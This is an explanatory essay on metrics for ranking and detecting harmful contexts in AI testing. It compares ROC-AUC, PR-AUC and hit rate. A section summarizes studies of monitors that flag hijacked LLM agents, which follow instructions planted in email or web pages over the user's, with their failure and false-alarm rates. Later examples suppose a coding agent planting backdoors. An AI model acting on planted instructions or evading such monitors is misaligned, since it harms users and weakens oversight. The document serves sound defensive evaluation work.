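Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared five tools for finding the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. The data had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a base rate close to that of the worked example. RNAmicro had the highest ROC-AUC, at 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.106 against 0.054 for RNAmicro.

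ROC-AUC can also rise because testers add easy contexts to the pool. Suppose they add 90,000 plainly harmless contexts, and ranker B puts them all at the bottom. Every harmful context keeps its rank, so the first 100 evaluations still find one. But ROC-AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.97, because most comparisons are now between a harmful context and one of the added ones. Richardson and colleagues saw ROC-AUC rise in the same way when they padded a dataset of antibody predictions with copies of its lowest-scoring negative. They argue that the score correctly reflects an easier problem. The two classes are easier to separate, but finding the harmful contexts still takes as many evaluations as before.

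### Detectors of hijacked agents

An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker planted there instead of the user's. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for such hijacks in the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends. They first audited eleven published evaluations, though this was not a systematic review and may have missed others. Only four of the eleven reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as ROC-AUC. In test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer than this in ordinary use.

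The researchers then tested detectors on two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic sessions in five domains, including banking and coding, and some of its harmless sessions are hard negatives. From AgentDojo, they used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 benign ones, recorded from five language models.

One detector was a logistic regression on the tools the agent called and on simple features such as the number of calls. Its ROC-AUC on AgentDrift was 0.879. The researchers set its alarm threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77.1% of the attacks and 19.2% of the harmless sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alerts were correct. At an attack rate of 2%, the same two rates give a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, precision falls to 0.004. A small neural network that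 processed the calls in order had a higher ROC-AUC (0.936) and higher precision at the 2% rate (0.238), but it flagged only 68% of the attacks.

The mix of harmless sessions changed precision about as much as a change in the attack rate would. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 is for the test set's mix, in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. The precision formula assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same, so it can't fully convert a result to a pool with a different mix of harmless sessions. For that, testers need a separate false-positive rate for each kind.

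Two detectors can have almost the same ROC-AUC and very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, its ROC-AUC was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the monitor's standard decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign runs and the Claude version 3.8%. At an attack rate of 2%, their precision would be 0.096 and 0.320, respectively. The Claude estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because that version flagged only about 15 of the 392 benign runs. It did much worse on AgentDrift, where its precision was 0.054.

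A high score can also depend on quirks of one dataset. A detector that read the full text of each session scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alarms there, but it scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, hardly better than chance. It had learned the templates used to generate each type of session in AgentDrift. None of the other detectors trained on AgentDrift beat chance on AgentDojo either.

The study tests alarm thresholds, which is related to ranking but not the same task. At its threshold, the logistic regression sends 203 of every 1,000 sessions to an analyst, and 7.6% of those are attacks. A team with time for only ten would take the ten highest scores, and the share of attacks among them is probably higher. Average precision over the whole ranking, reweighted to the 2% attack rate, was 0.232. Even a precision of 7.6% is nearly four times what choosing sessions at random would give.

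### The case for ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC stays the same as positives become rarer, while the precision at that ROC-AUC falls. Richardson and colleagues are right that rare positives don't inflate ROC-AUC, though many researchers say they do. If two pools contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless contexts, testers can compare ROC-AUC between them even when one has a base rate of 10% and the other 1%, which they can't do with precision.

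ROC-AUC also uses every harmful context in the pool. Ranking B has one harmful context in its first 100 places, as a random order would on average, so a count over those 100 can't distinguish B from a ranker with no signal. ROC-AUC can, because B scores 0.65 over all 990,000 pairs and a random ranking of this pool would almost never score above 0.6. Someone developing a ranker might want to keep B's signal and combine it with others.

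McDermott and colleagues also argue for using ROC-AUC to compare methods before anyone knows how people will use them. Without knowing how many evaluations will be run or how serious each kind of error is, there is no reason to value one corrected mistake above another, and ROC-AUC weights them all equally. This could matter for a ranking like C, which is useless with 100 evaluations but the best of the three with 1,000. The argument applies well to a researcher who publishes a ranker for unknown users. It is weaker for testers who know even roughly how many evaluations they can run, since they have a good reason to care more about the top of the ranking.

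Richardson and colleagues accept this exception. For a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibody sequences, they recommend measuring just the left end of the ROC curve.

### Measuring only the left end of the curve

The *partial ROC-AUC* is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate $\phi$. A perfect ranker has an area of $\phi$ in this strip and the diagonal has $\phi^2/2$. A standard rescaling, the McClish correction, puts these back at 1 and 0.5:

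$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{area} - \phi^2/2}{\phi - \phi^2/2}\right).$$

A simpler alternative is recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, which is the height of the ROC curve at one point. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for privacy attacks, at rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and also recommend plotting the full curve on logarithmic axes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10% for monitors of misuse by agents. It avoids the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because F1 depends on how common harm is in the benchmark.

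The limit on the false-positive rate matters a great deal, as the three rankings show:

| Ranking | Partial ROC-AUC to 10% | Partial ROC-AUC to 1% | Recall at 10% | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 37% | 30% |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 14% | 1% |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |

With the limit at 10%, both measures still rank C first, because the limit lets in 990 harmless contexts and C's harmful ones come after only 500. With the limit at 1%, A ranks first, which is right for a budget of 100. Richardson and colleagues suggest a limit of 10% even for the researcher with 100,000 sequences. That would let in nearly 10,000 negatives, about a hundred times what the researcher can test, so a limit of 0.1% would fit much better.

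These measures can expose failures that ROC-AUC hides. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors that read agents' internal activations, and requires them to catch at least 80% of positives at false-positive limits of both 5% and 10%. On two test sets, the monitors had ROC-AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but both failed the requirement. The first caught 64% of positives at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit, and the second caught 72% and 78%.

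Recall at a single false-positive rate can change abruptly. For ranking C, it is zero at 5% and 100% at 6%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Expressed as average recall, this area is 31% for A, 3% for B and 15% for C, which puts A first even though the range extends to 10%. Measuring the lowest rates requires a large pool of benign runs. With 392 benign runs, as in AgentDojo, a single false positive is already a rate of 0.26%.

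A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee good precision either. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) criticises recent work on privacy attacks for reporting recall at false-positive rates of 1% or less without considering how rare members (records used in training) are in the population. If 0.1% of contexts are harmful, a ranker that catches half of them at a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision under 5%.

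Testers also have to convert their budget into a false-positive rate, and the conversion depends on the pool and sometimes on the ranker. A rate of 1% allows 99 harmless contexts in the pool of 10,000 but 9,900 in a pool a hundred times as large with the same base rate. In the pool of 10,000, reaching that rate takes 129 evaluations with ranking A, because 30 harmful contexts also come up, but only 99 with ranking C, where none do.

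## PR-AUC: what it rewards, how to compute it and the dispute over it

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis at each cut-off in the ranking, using the same cut-offs as a ROC curve. *PR-AUC* is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect ranker and roughly the base rate for a random ranking, so a score of 0.05 can be respectable when one context in a hundred is harmful.

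Unlike the false-positive rate, precision doesn't depend on how many harmless contexts lie below the cut-off. Adding 90,000 plainly harmless contexts to the bottom of ranking B raised its ROC-AUC from 0.65 to 0.97, but would not change its PR-AUC, computed as described below.

The usual estimate of the area is *average precision*. If the harmful contexts are at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_R$, the precision at the $i$-th of them is $i/r_i$, and average precision is the mean of these values:

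$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) explain how to interpret PR-AUC in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*. If you pick a harmful context at random and evaluate every context from the top of the ranking down to it, PR-AUC is the expected share of those evaluations that find harm.

Here is the calculation for ten contexts, with harmful ones at ranks 1, 3 and 6:

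| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Harmful so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Only the precisions at the three harmful contexts count, so average precision is $(1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50)/3$, or 0.72.

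For the pool of 10,000, the same formula gives:

| Ranking | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Where the PR-AUC comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.300 from ranks 1 to 30, 0.014 from the other 70 harmful contexts |
| B | 0.648 | 0.014 | equal amounts from all 100 |
| C | 0.949 | 0.089 | 0.024 from ranks 501 to 550, 0.065 from ranks 551 to 600 |

A and B have nearly the same ROC-AUC, but A's PR-AUC is 22 times as high as B's. Almost all of A's PR-AUC comes from the 30 harmful contexts it ranks at the top, where precision is 100%. Precision falls to 18% at the next harmful context, at rank 172, and to 1% at the last one.

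The common description of PR-AUC as a measure that weights the top of the ranking is only roughly right. In ranking B, precision is 1/70 at every harmful context, so the one at rank 7,000 adds as much as the one at rank 70. In ranking C, precision rises from 0.2% at the first harmful context to 17% at the last, so the bottom of the block adds the most. C also scores above B, although B finds one harmful context in the first 100 evaluations and C finds none.

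### Straight lines, small samples and ties

Different ways of computing PR-AUC can give different values for the same ranking. The most common mistake is to join the points of the curve with straight lines, as for a ROC curve. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) explains why this fails. On a ROC curve, any point on the line between two cut-offs can be reached by choosing between them with a weighted coin. As the coin's weight changes, the expected numbers of true and false positives change linearly, but precision generally doesn't, because its denominator is the sum of the two and changes as well.

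Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One cut-off includes five positives and five negatives, a precision of 0.50. A lower cut-off includes ten positives and 30 negatives, a precision of 0.25. Between the two, each extra positive comes with five extra negatives, so the precision at six positives is 6/16, or 0.375. A straight line between the two points would give 0.45.

The error grows when the points are farther apart. If ranking A is measured only at rank 30 and at the bottom of the pool, a straight line between those two points gives a PR-AUC of 0.65, twice the correct figure, while interpolating the counts gives 0.32. Davis and Goadrich report a worse case, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the straight line gives 0.50 and the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

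Using every rank reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the ranking of ten, precision falls from 1.00 to 0.50 between ranks 1 and 2 while recall stays at one third, so the curve drops vertically there. Straight lines that start from the top of each drop give an area of 0.81 (the "upper trapezoid" estimate), and lines that start from the bottom give 0.68 (the "lower trapezoid" estimate). Average precision lies between the two.

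Boyd and colleagues compared eight estimators on simulated scores for which they knew the true area. The upper trapezoid tended to overestimate the area. So did the method that first takes the convex hull of the ROC curve, even with 10,000 examples. An estimator that assumes normally distributed scores converged to the wrong value when the scores were not normal. They recommend average precision, the lower trapezoid, or interpolating the counts through the median precision at each recall. With only ten positives, no estimator was clearly best, and most overestimated the area.

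They also tested confidence intervals and found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test data, missed the true value too often when positives were few. Cross-validation did even worse. A simple formula did better. It converts the estimate $\hat\theta$ to log-odds, $\ln(\hat\theta/(1-\hat\theta))$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{R\,\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}$, and converts back. The statistics package MedCalc uses the same method, according to its *Precision–Recall Curves*. For ranking A, the 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.41. The formula uses the number of harmful contexts, $R$, but not the size of the pool, so labelling more harmless contexts doesn't narrow the interval. If the 100 harmful contexts were ten faults in ten wordings each, it would be safer to set $R$ to 10, which widens the interval to between 0.11 and 0.64.

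Tied scores, which are common when a language model rates each context from 1 to 10, can distort the result more than any of this. Suppose a ranker gives its top rating to 300 contexts, of which 30 are harmful. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe three ways to handle such a group. The group adds 0.30 to the average precision of our pool if the harmful contexts come first and 0.016 if they come last. Treating the group as a single cut-off gives each of the 30 a precision of 10% and adds 0.03, which is much closer to what a tester picking from the group at random would find. A sorting routine that keeps tied items in their original order will produce the 0.30 if the data file lists the harmful contexts first.

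### The usual case for PR-AUC

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC agree on which of two rankers is better when one ranker's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere. Davis and Goadrich prove that, in a fixed pool, this happens if and only if its precision-recall curve is also at least as high everywhere. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that PR-AUC is highest when the ranker orders items by how much likelier their features are among positives than among negatives. This order also gives the highest ROC-AUC, because it has the lowest possible false-positive rate at every level of recall.

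The two areas can therefore disagree only about rankers whose curves cross, as those of A, B and C do. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranker places more than half of the positives very high in its ranking, which gives it a PR-AUC of 0.514, and its ROC-AUC is 0.813. The other has a higher ROC-AUC, 0.875, but a PR-AUC of only 0.038.

The standard argument is that PR-AUC is a better guide than ROC-AUC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier support it with a simulation of two classifiers that both had a ROC-AUC of 0.8, though one ranked more positives near the top. They ran each on 1,000 positives with 1,000 negatives, then with 10,000 negatives. At the cut-off where the weaker classifier had caught half of the positives, its false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve didn't change.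 PR-AUC fell with the precision, and in both settings it was higher for the classifier with more positives near the top.

PR-AUC also separated some tools that had similar ROC-AUCs. On one of Saito and Rehmsmeier's microRNA datasets, MiRFinder had a ROC-AUC of 0.992 and RNAfold, a general-purpose tool included as a baseline, had 0.964, but their PR-AUCs were 0.945 and 0.670. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for imbalanced data, though few researchers used these plots at the time. Of the 33 genome-wide studies with imbalanced data that they reviewed, 22 used ROC and only four used precision-recall.

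Researchers now make the same argument for detecting failures of language models. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) use a model's token probabilities to predict whether its reasoning will end in a wrong answer. They chose PR-AUC as their main metric because the classes were imbalanced, but the failure rates ranged from 5% to 84%, and at the upper end correct answers are the rare class. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, also prefers PR-AUC and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

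### McDermott and colleagues' reply

McDermott and colleagues argue that this reasoning is wrong and that imbalance alone never makes PR-AUC the better measure. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form. Let $t$ be the score of a random harmful context, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of harmless contexts that score above it, $S(t)$ the share of the whole pool that scores above it, and $\pi$ the base rate. Then

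$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{S(t)}\right].$$

For each harmful context, PR-AUC divides the false-positive rate by the share of the pool ranked above that context, then averages the results. This multiplies the false-positive rate by 100 for a harmful context with 1% of the pool above it, but only by 2 for one in the middle of the ranking. The factor $1-\pi$ is the same for every ranker tested on the same pool, so it can't affect which ranker scores higher. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures depends on how much someone cares about errors near the top.

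Imbalance does still affect how far the two measures can diverge. At the threshold where a ranker has caught half of the harmful contexts, those contexts alone make up $\pi/2$ of the pool, so $S(t)$ can't be smaller than that. PR-AUC can then multiply the false-positive rate at that threshold by at most 4 in a balanced pool, but by up to 200 at a base rate of 1%. Someone who cares about the top of the ranking therefore has more to lose by using ROC-AUC at the 1% base rate, even though rarity isn't the reason they care about the top.

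The second theorem implies that swapping a harmful context with the harmless one directly above it raises PR-AUC more near the top of the ranking, but raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere. In the ranking of ten, moving the harmful context at rank 3 up one place raises average precision by 0.11, and moving the one at rank 6 up one place raises it by 0.03. In ranking A, a swap at rank 172 raises average precision about a thousand times as much as one at rank 9,970.

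McDermott and colleagues state this theorem without exceptions, but it has some for average precision. Moving the $i$-th harmful context up one place from rank $r$ adds $i/(R\,r(r-1))$ to average precision, so the gain depends on both the rank and how many harmful contexts are already above it. For example, if a ranking has five harmless contexts, then a harmful one, a harmless one and a harmful one, moving the first harmful context up one place adds 0.017, while moving the second up one place adds 0.018. In most rankings, the higher swap still adds more.

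They also traced how the claim had spread by searching more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend precision-recall *curves* for skewed data but never say that the area under them is the better way to choose a model.

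A common complaint about ROC-AUC is that its values look misleadingly high. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a problem when communicating a result, but say it is irrelevant to choosing between models. For that purpose, it matters which improvements the measure rewards. When the budget is 100, the trouble with ranking C's 0.949 is that it is higher than A's 0.646, not that it is high in itself.

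### What a fixed testing budget changes

McDermott and colleagues do recommend PR-AUC for some tasks, such as picking molecules for a drug trial, where only the most promising candidates go on to expensive experiments. They recommend ROC-AUC when missing a positive is very harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter in that case are far down the ranking.

A search for harmful contexts resembles the drug trial because each evaluation is expensive, and the screening programme because a missed backdoor could be disastrous. A screening programme can lower its threshold until it misses very few patients, but testers with only 100 evaluations can't lower theirs, however serious the harm they might miss. The drug trial is therefore the better comparison for them.

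There is a good argument for weighting the top of the ranking here, but it depends on how few contexts testers can evaluate, not on how rare harm is. It would apply just as well if half the pool were harmful and testers could still evaluate only 1% of it, and it would be much weaker if harm were rare but they could evaluate half the pool.

The budget also doesn't justify PR-AUC's weights. With exactly 100 evaluations, swapping two neighbours can change the number of harmful contexts found only if they are at ranks 100 and 101. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 affects PR-AUC far more, but for the testers it changes only the order in which they see the results. PR-AUC also averages over every level of recall, even though reaching the last harmful context in ranking A would take 9,970 evaluations.

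*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects PR-AUC on related grounds. Its goal is to detect as many positives as possible while capping the share of detections that are false, whereas PR-AUC rewards high precision at every level of recall. Testers with a budget also have a cap, but on the number of evaluations. PR-AUC probably suits them best when they know they will test only a small part of the pool but not exactly how much.

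### Common and rare kinds of harm

McDermott and colleagues' third theorem is the most worrying for harm search. Suppose the pool contains two groups, positives are much rarer in one of them, and the scores in that rarer group are calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of its items with a score of 0.2 are positive. As the base rate in that group approaches zero, the single swap that would raise PR-AUC the most almost certainly involves two items from the other group. Calibrated scores in the rarer group are low, so its items rank far down the list, where corrections raise PR-AUC very little.

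They tested this with two synthetic groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and an overall ROC-AUC of about 0.85. In each of 50 steps, they made the swap that most improved the chosen measure. Choosing swaps by PR-AUC favoured the 5% group, while choosing them by ROC-AUC improved both groups about equally. In a second version, they shuffled the scores slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles and repeated this 25 times. When they selected by PR-AUC, the ROC-AUC of the 1% group fell.

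The experiment is small. The first version used 200 items per group and the second used 100, so the group with the lower base rate had only one or two positives, and the results summarize 20 random datasets. On four real datasets, with groups defined by sex or race, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, PR-AUC favoured the group with more positives more strongly than ROC-AUC did. The researchers also acknowledge that the theorem's calibration condition is demanding.

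For harm search, each group could be the contexts that test for one kind of harm. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful contexts in our pool lead a model to give dangerous medical advice and 20 lead a coding agent to plant a backdoor. Ranking D puts the 80 medical contexts first and spreads the backdoor contexts evenly over the rest of the pool, as a random order would on average. Ranking E starts with 50 harmless contexts and then lists all 100 harmful ones, with a backdoor context in every fifth place.

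| | Ranking D | Ranking E |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, all harm | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| PR-AUC, all harm | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| PR-AUC, medical advice only | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| PR-AUC, backdoors only | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Found in the first 100 | 80 medical, 0 backdoors | 40 medical, 10 backdoors |

PR-AUC is much higher for D, which is the right choice for finding as many harmful contexts as possible in 100 evaluations. But a lab that chose D would release the model without knowing that it plants backdoors. Most labs would rather find 50 harmful contexts of two kinds than 80 of one. ROC-AUC is higher for E here, but it doesn't reliably reveal this kind of failure either, since a ranker that is no better than chance on backdoors still scores 0.90.

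Testers can fix this by reporting PR-AUC for each kind of harm as well as for all kinds together. To compute it for one kind, they remove the harmful contexts of every other kind from the ranking and apply the usual formula. In ranking A, if the 30 harmful contexts at the top are all of one kind and the other 70 are of other kinds, the overall PR-AUC is 0.31, but the first kind scores 1.00 and the rest score 0.007, the level expected by chance.

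Scores for rare kinds are noisy. If a kind has only five harmful contexts, moving the first of them from rank 2 to rank 1 changes its average precision by 0.10. Comparing scores between kinds is also risky, because PR-AUC depends on the base rate. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, show that even the worst possible ranking has some area under its curve, and that this minimum depends only on the base rate. The minimum is about 0.005 when 1% of contexts are harmful and 0.31 when half are. A score of 0.3 for backdoors could therefore reflect a better ranker than 0.5 for medical advice. Testers should compare different rankers on the same kind of harm.

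## Hit rate in the top fraction of the ranking

Testers who know how many contexts they can evaluate don't need an average over every cut-off. They can measure the ranking at the one cut-off where their budget runs out. Suppose the budget covers a fraction $f$ of a pool of $N$ contexts, and $h$ of the top $fN$ contexts turn out to be harmful. The *hit rate* at $f$ is the share of these evaluations that find harm:

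$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{h}{fN}.$$

This is the precision at that cut-off. *Recall at $f$* is $h/R$, the share of all harmful contexts that the testers find. *Lift* is the hit rate divided by the base rate $\pi = R/N$. A lift of 3 means that the testers find three times as many harmful contexts as they would on average by choosing the same number of contexts at random.

Since $h$ equals the hit rate times $fN$, recall follows directly from the hit rate:

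$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hit rate} \times fN}{R} = \frac{\text{hit rate} \times f}{\pi} = f \times \text{lift}.$$

In the pool of 10,000, ranking A has 36 harmful contexts in its top 10%. Its hit rate there is 3.6%, its lift is 3.6 and its recall is $0.036 \times 0.10/0.01$, or 36%. Broadwater and Broadwater point out that lift and recall at the same cut-off both scale the same count, so high values for both are not separate pieces of evidence.

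The hit rate doesn't depend on the order of contexts within the top fraction or below it. If the 30 harmful contexts at the top of ranking A were at ranks 71 to 100 instead of 1 to 30, its hit rate in the top 1% would still be 30%. This makes no difference to testers who will certainly run all 100 evaluations. Testers who might have to stop after 50 should also measure the hit rate in the top 50, because the rearranged ranking would have no harmful contexts there.

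### Another measure with the same name

Papers on recommender systems, which choose films or products for each user, often use "hit rate" for the share of users whose top $K$ recommendations include at least one item they wanted. That number can be very different from the hit rate as defined here, which is the share of evaluations that find harm. Suppose testers have ten pools, one for each kind of harm, and evaluate the top 100 contexts in each. If they find one harmful context in each of eight pools and none in the other two, the recommender version of the hit rate is 80%, but the hit rate as defined here is 0.8%, because only eight of the 1,000 evaluations find harm.

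The recommender version needs many lists, because for a single list it can only be 0 or 1. It never falls as the lists get longer. Once each list includes every item, it reaches 100%, provided every user wanted at least one, whereas precision equals the base rate. If a paper doesn't define the term, a hit rate that keeps rising with $K$ towards 100% is probably the recommender version.

### The highest possible score

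Testers can't find more harmful contexts than they evaluate, or more than the pool contains. The count $h$ is therefore at most the smaller of $fN$ and $R$, which limits all three measures:

| | Highest hit rate | Highest recall | Highest lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ smaller than the base rate | 100% | $f/\pi$ | $1/\pi$ |
| $f$ larger than the base rate | $\pi/f$ | 100% | $1/f$ |

Suppose a pool of 10,000 contexts contains ten harmful ones (0.1%), and testers evaluate the top 1%, or 100 contexts. Even a perfect ranker has a hit rate of only 10%, because the other 90 contexts must be harmless. A hit rate of 6%, though far below 100%, means that the testers found six of the ten harmful contexts, 60 times as many as random selection would find on average.

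Recall has the opposite problem when the budget is small. If 5% of the pool is harmful and testers evaluate 1% of it, they can't find more than 20% of the harmful contexts.

Dividing the result by the highest possible value gives the *share of the attainable maximum*:

$$\frac{h}{\min(fN,\,R)}.$$

This equals the hit rate when the budget is smaller than the number of harmful contexts, and recall when it is larger. In the 0.1% example, six harmful contexts out of a possible ten gives 60%. The hit rate and recall are equal when the budget matches the number of harmful contexts, as in the top 1% of the worked example. Search-engine researchers call the score at that cut-off *R-precision*. Stanford NLP recommends it for averaging over queries, because a perfect search engine always scores 1. With a fixed cut-off of 20 documents, a perfect engine would score only 0.4 on a query that has eight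 relevant documents.

The ceiling can also hide a difference between two rankers. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ways to choose which of a language model's answers people should check before users see them. With 360 wrong answers in a test set of 720 and a budget of 144 checks, no ranking could catch more than 40% of the wrong answers. Ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong caught 39.5%, and a ranking that also considered how serious the error was and how easily someone could correct it caught 40.0%. When the researchers reduced the share of wrong answers to 25% but still checked a fifth of the set, the ceiling rose to 80%, and the two rankings caught 67% and 77%. When only 5% of answers were wrong, the rankings tied well below the ceiling.

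Even at the maximum hit rate, the two rankings found different errors. About 102 of the errors the second ranking caught could be corrected mechanically from the source evidence, compared with 43 for the first. The errors were artificial, and the researchers set the values for ease of correction and seriousness by hand, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real use. But a hit rate counts every positive equally, while testers searching for harmful contexts may care which ones they find.

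### The enrichment factor in drug screening

Chemists use lift, which they call the *enrichment factor*, to evaluate virtual screening. In virtual screening, software ranks a library of molecules by how likely they are to act on a biological target, and a laboratory tests those near the top. *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (Truchon and Bayly, 2007) showed that ROC-AUC is a poor way to compare rankings when only the top matters, and criticised the enrichment factor for ignoring the order on each side of the cut-off. The paper proposed BEDROC, which gives active molecules exponentially less weight the further down the ranking they are. BEDROC has no sharp cut-off, but researchers still have to choose how fast the weights fall.

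Rankings A and C come in one order by ROC-AUC and in the opposite order by the number of harmful contexts found in the first 100. Nicholls, cited in the review *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, argues that ROC-AUC is enough because it correlates with BEDROC in simulations of virtual screening, but a correlation across many rankings doesn't settle the choice between two particular ones.

The enrichment factor has the same ceiling as lift, which makes it hard to compare between pools. Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017), in *The power metric*, simulated rankings of 5,000 molecules, always drawing the positions of the active ones from the same distribution, and changed only how many were active. The averages for the top 1% were:

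| Active molecules in the pool | Hit rate | Enrichment factor | Highest possible enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 17.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 70% | 13.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 100% | 5.0 | 5 |

The ranker scores highest in the last pool by hit rate but lowest there by enrichment factor. Chemists also report the enrichment factor as a share of its attainable maximum, called the *relative enrichment factor*. The paper on *ES-Screen*, a virtual screening method, mainly reports this version because the plain enrichment factor depends on the number of active molecules. But the relative version also depends on that number. In the simulation, the relative enrichment factor rises from 17% to 100%, the same as the hit rate.

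The relative version also changes with the cut-off, even when the ranker's quality doesn't. Lopes and colleagues simulated 10,000 molecules, 250 of them active, and found that the share of the attainable maximum fell from 42% in the top 0.5% to 36% in the top 2.5%, then rose to 85% in the top 10%. Up to 2.5%, the share is the hit rate, which tends to fall as testers go further down a good ranking. Beyond that, it is recall, which can't fall. A share of the maximum should therefore be reported with its cut-off, because comparing shares from different cut-offs can mislead.

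Lopes and colleagues wanted a measure that stays steady across base rates and cut-offs. They rejected Youden's index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In a pool of 10,000 molecules with 100 active ones, one method might select 4,050 and find 90 active ones, while another selects 150 and finds 51. Youden's index is 0.5 for both. They proposed the *power metric*, which is the true-positive rate divided by the sum of the two rates. It is steadier, but it barely distinguishes good rankers from better ones. In simulated pools of the same size, a ranker with about 17 active molecules in the first 100 scored 0.95, and one with about 31 scored 0.98.

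For rankers tested on the same pool at the same cut-off, none of these alternatives to the hit rate changes which ranker scores best. De Winter and Lopes (2018), in *Reply to the comment made by Šicho, Vorśilák and Svozil*, write both the enrichment factor and the power metric as functions of precision and the shares of active and inactive molecules, and both rise whenever precision rises. The hit rate is the easiest to explain, so there is little reason to use a more complicated measure in this case.

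### Choosing the fraction

The choice of $f$ can reverse the order of two rankers. In the worked example, the hit rates are:

| Ranking | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 6% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| B | 1% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10% |
| Perfect ranker | 100% | 20% | 16.7% | 10% |

Ranking A is the best of the three in both the top 1% and the top 5%. Ranking C finds nothing in the top 5% but matches a perfect ranker in the top 6%. A and C are tied at 533 evaluations, and C is ahead from 534 on. Someone who chose a round number for $f$ after seeing the results could make either ranking look better.

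To avoid this, testers should set $f$ from their rollout budget before they score any ranker. If they can run 15,000 rollouts, at 150 per context, they can evaluate 100 contexts, or 1% of the pool, and should choose A. At five rollouts per context, they can evaluate 3,000 contexts, or 30% of the pool. C is then the better choice, as long as five rollouts are enough to reveal the harm.

A fixed fraction, like a fixed false-positive rate, allows more evaluations in a larger pool, so testers should report the number of evaluations next to the percentage. If they don't know their exact budget, they can choose two or three plausible budgets in advance and report the hit rate at each.

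### Tied scores at the cut-off

When contexts with the same score fall on both sides of the cut-off, the hit rate depends on which of them the software happens to put first. For example, the ranker from the previous section gave its top rating to 300 contexts, 30 of them harmful. With a budget of 100, all the evaluated contexts come from this group, so the hit rate could be anything from 0% to 30%. Picking at random from the group would give 10% on average.

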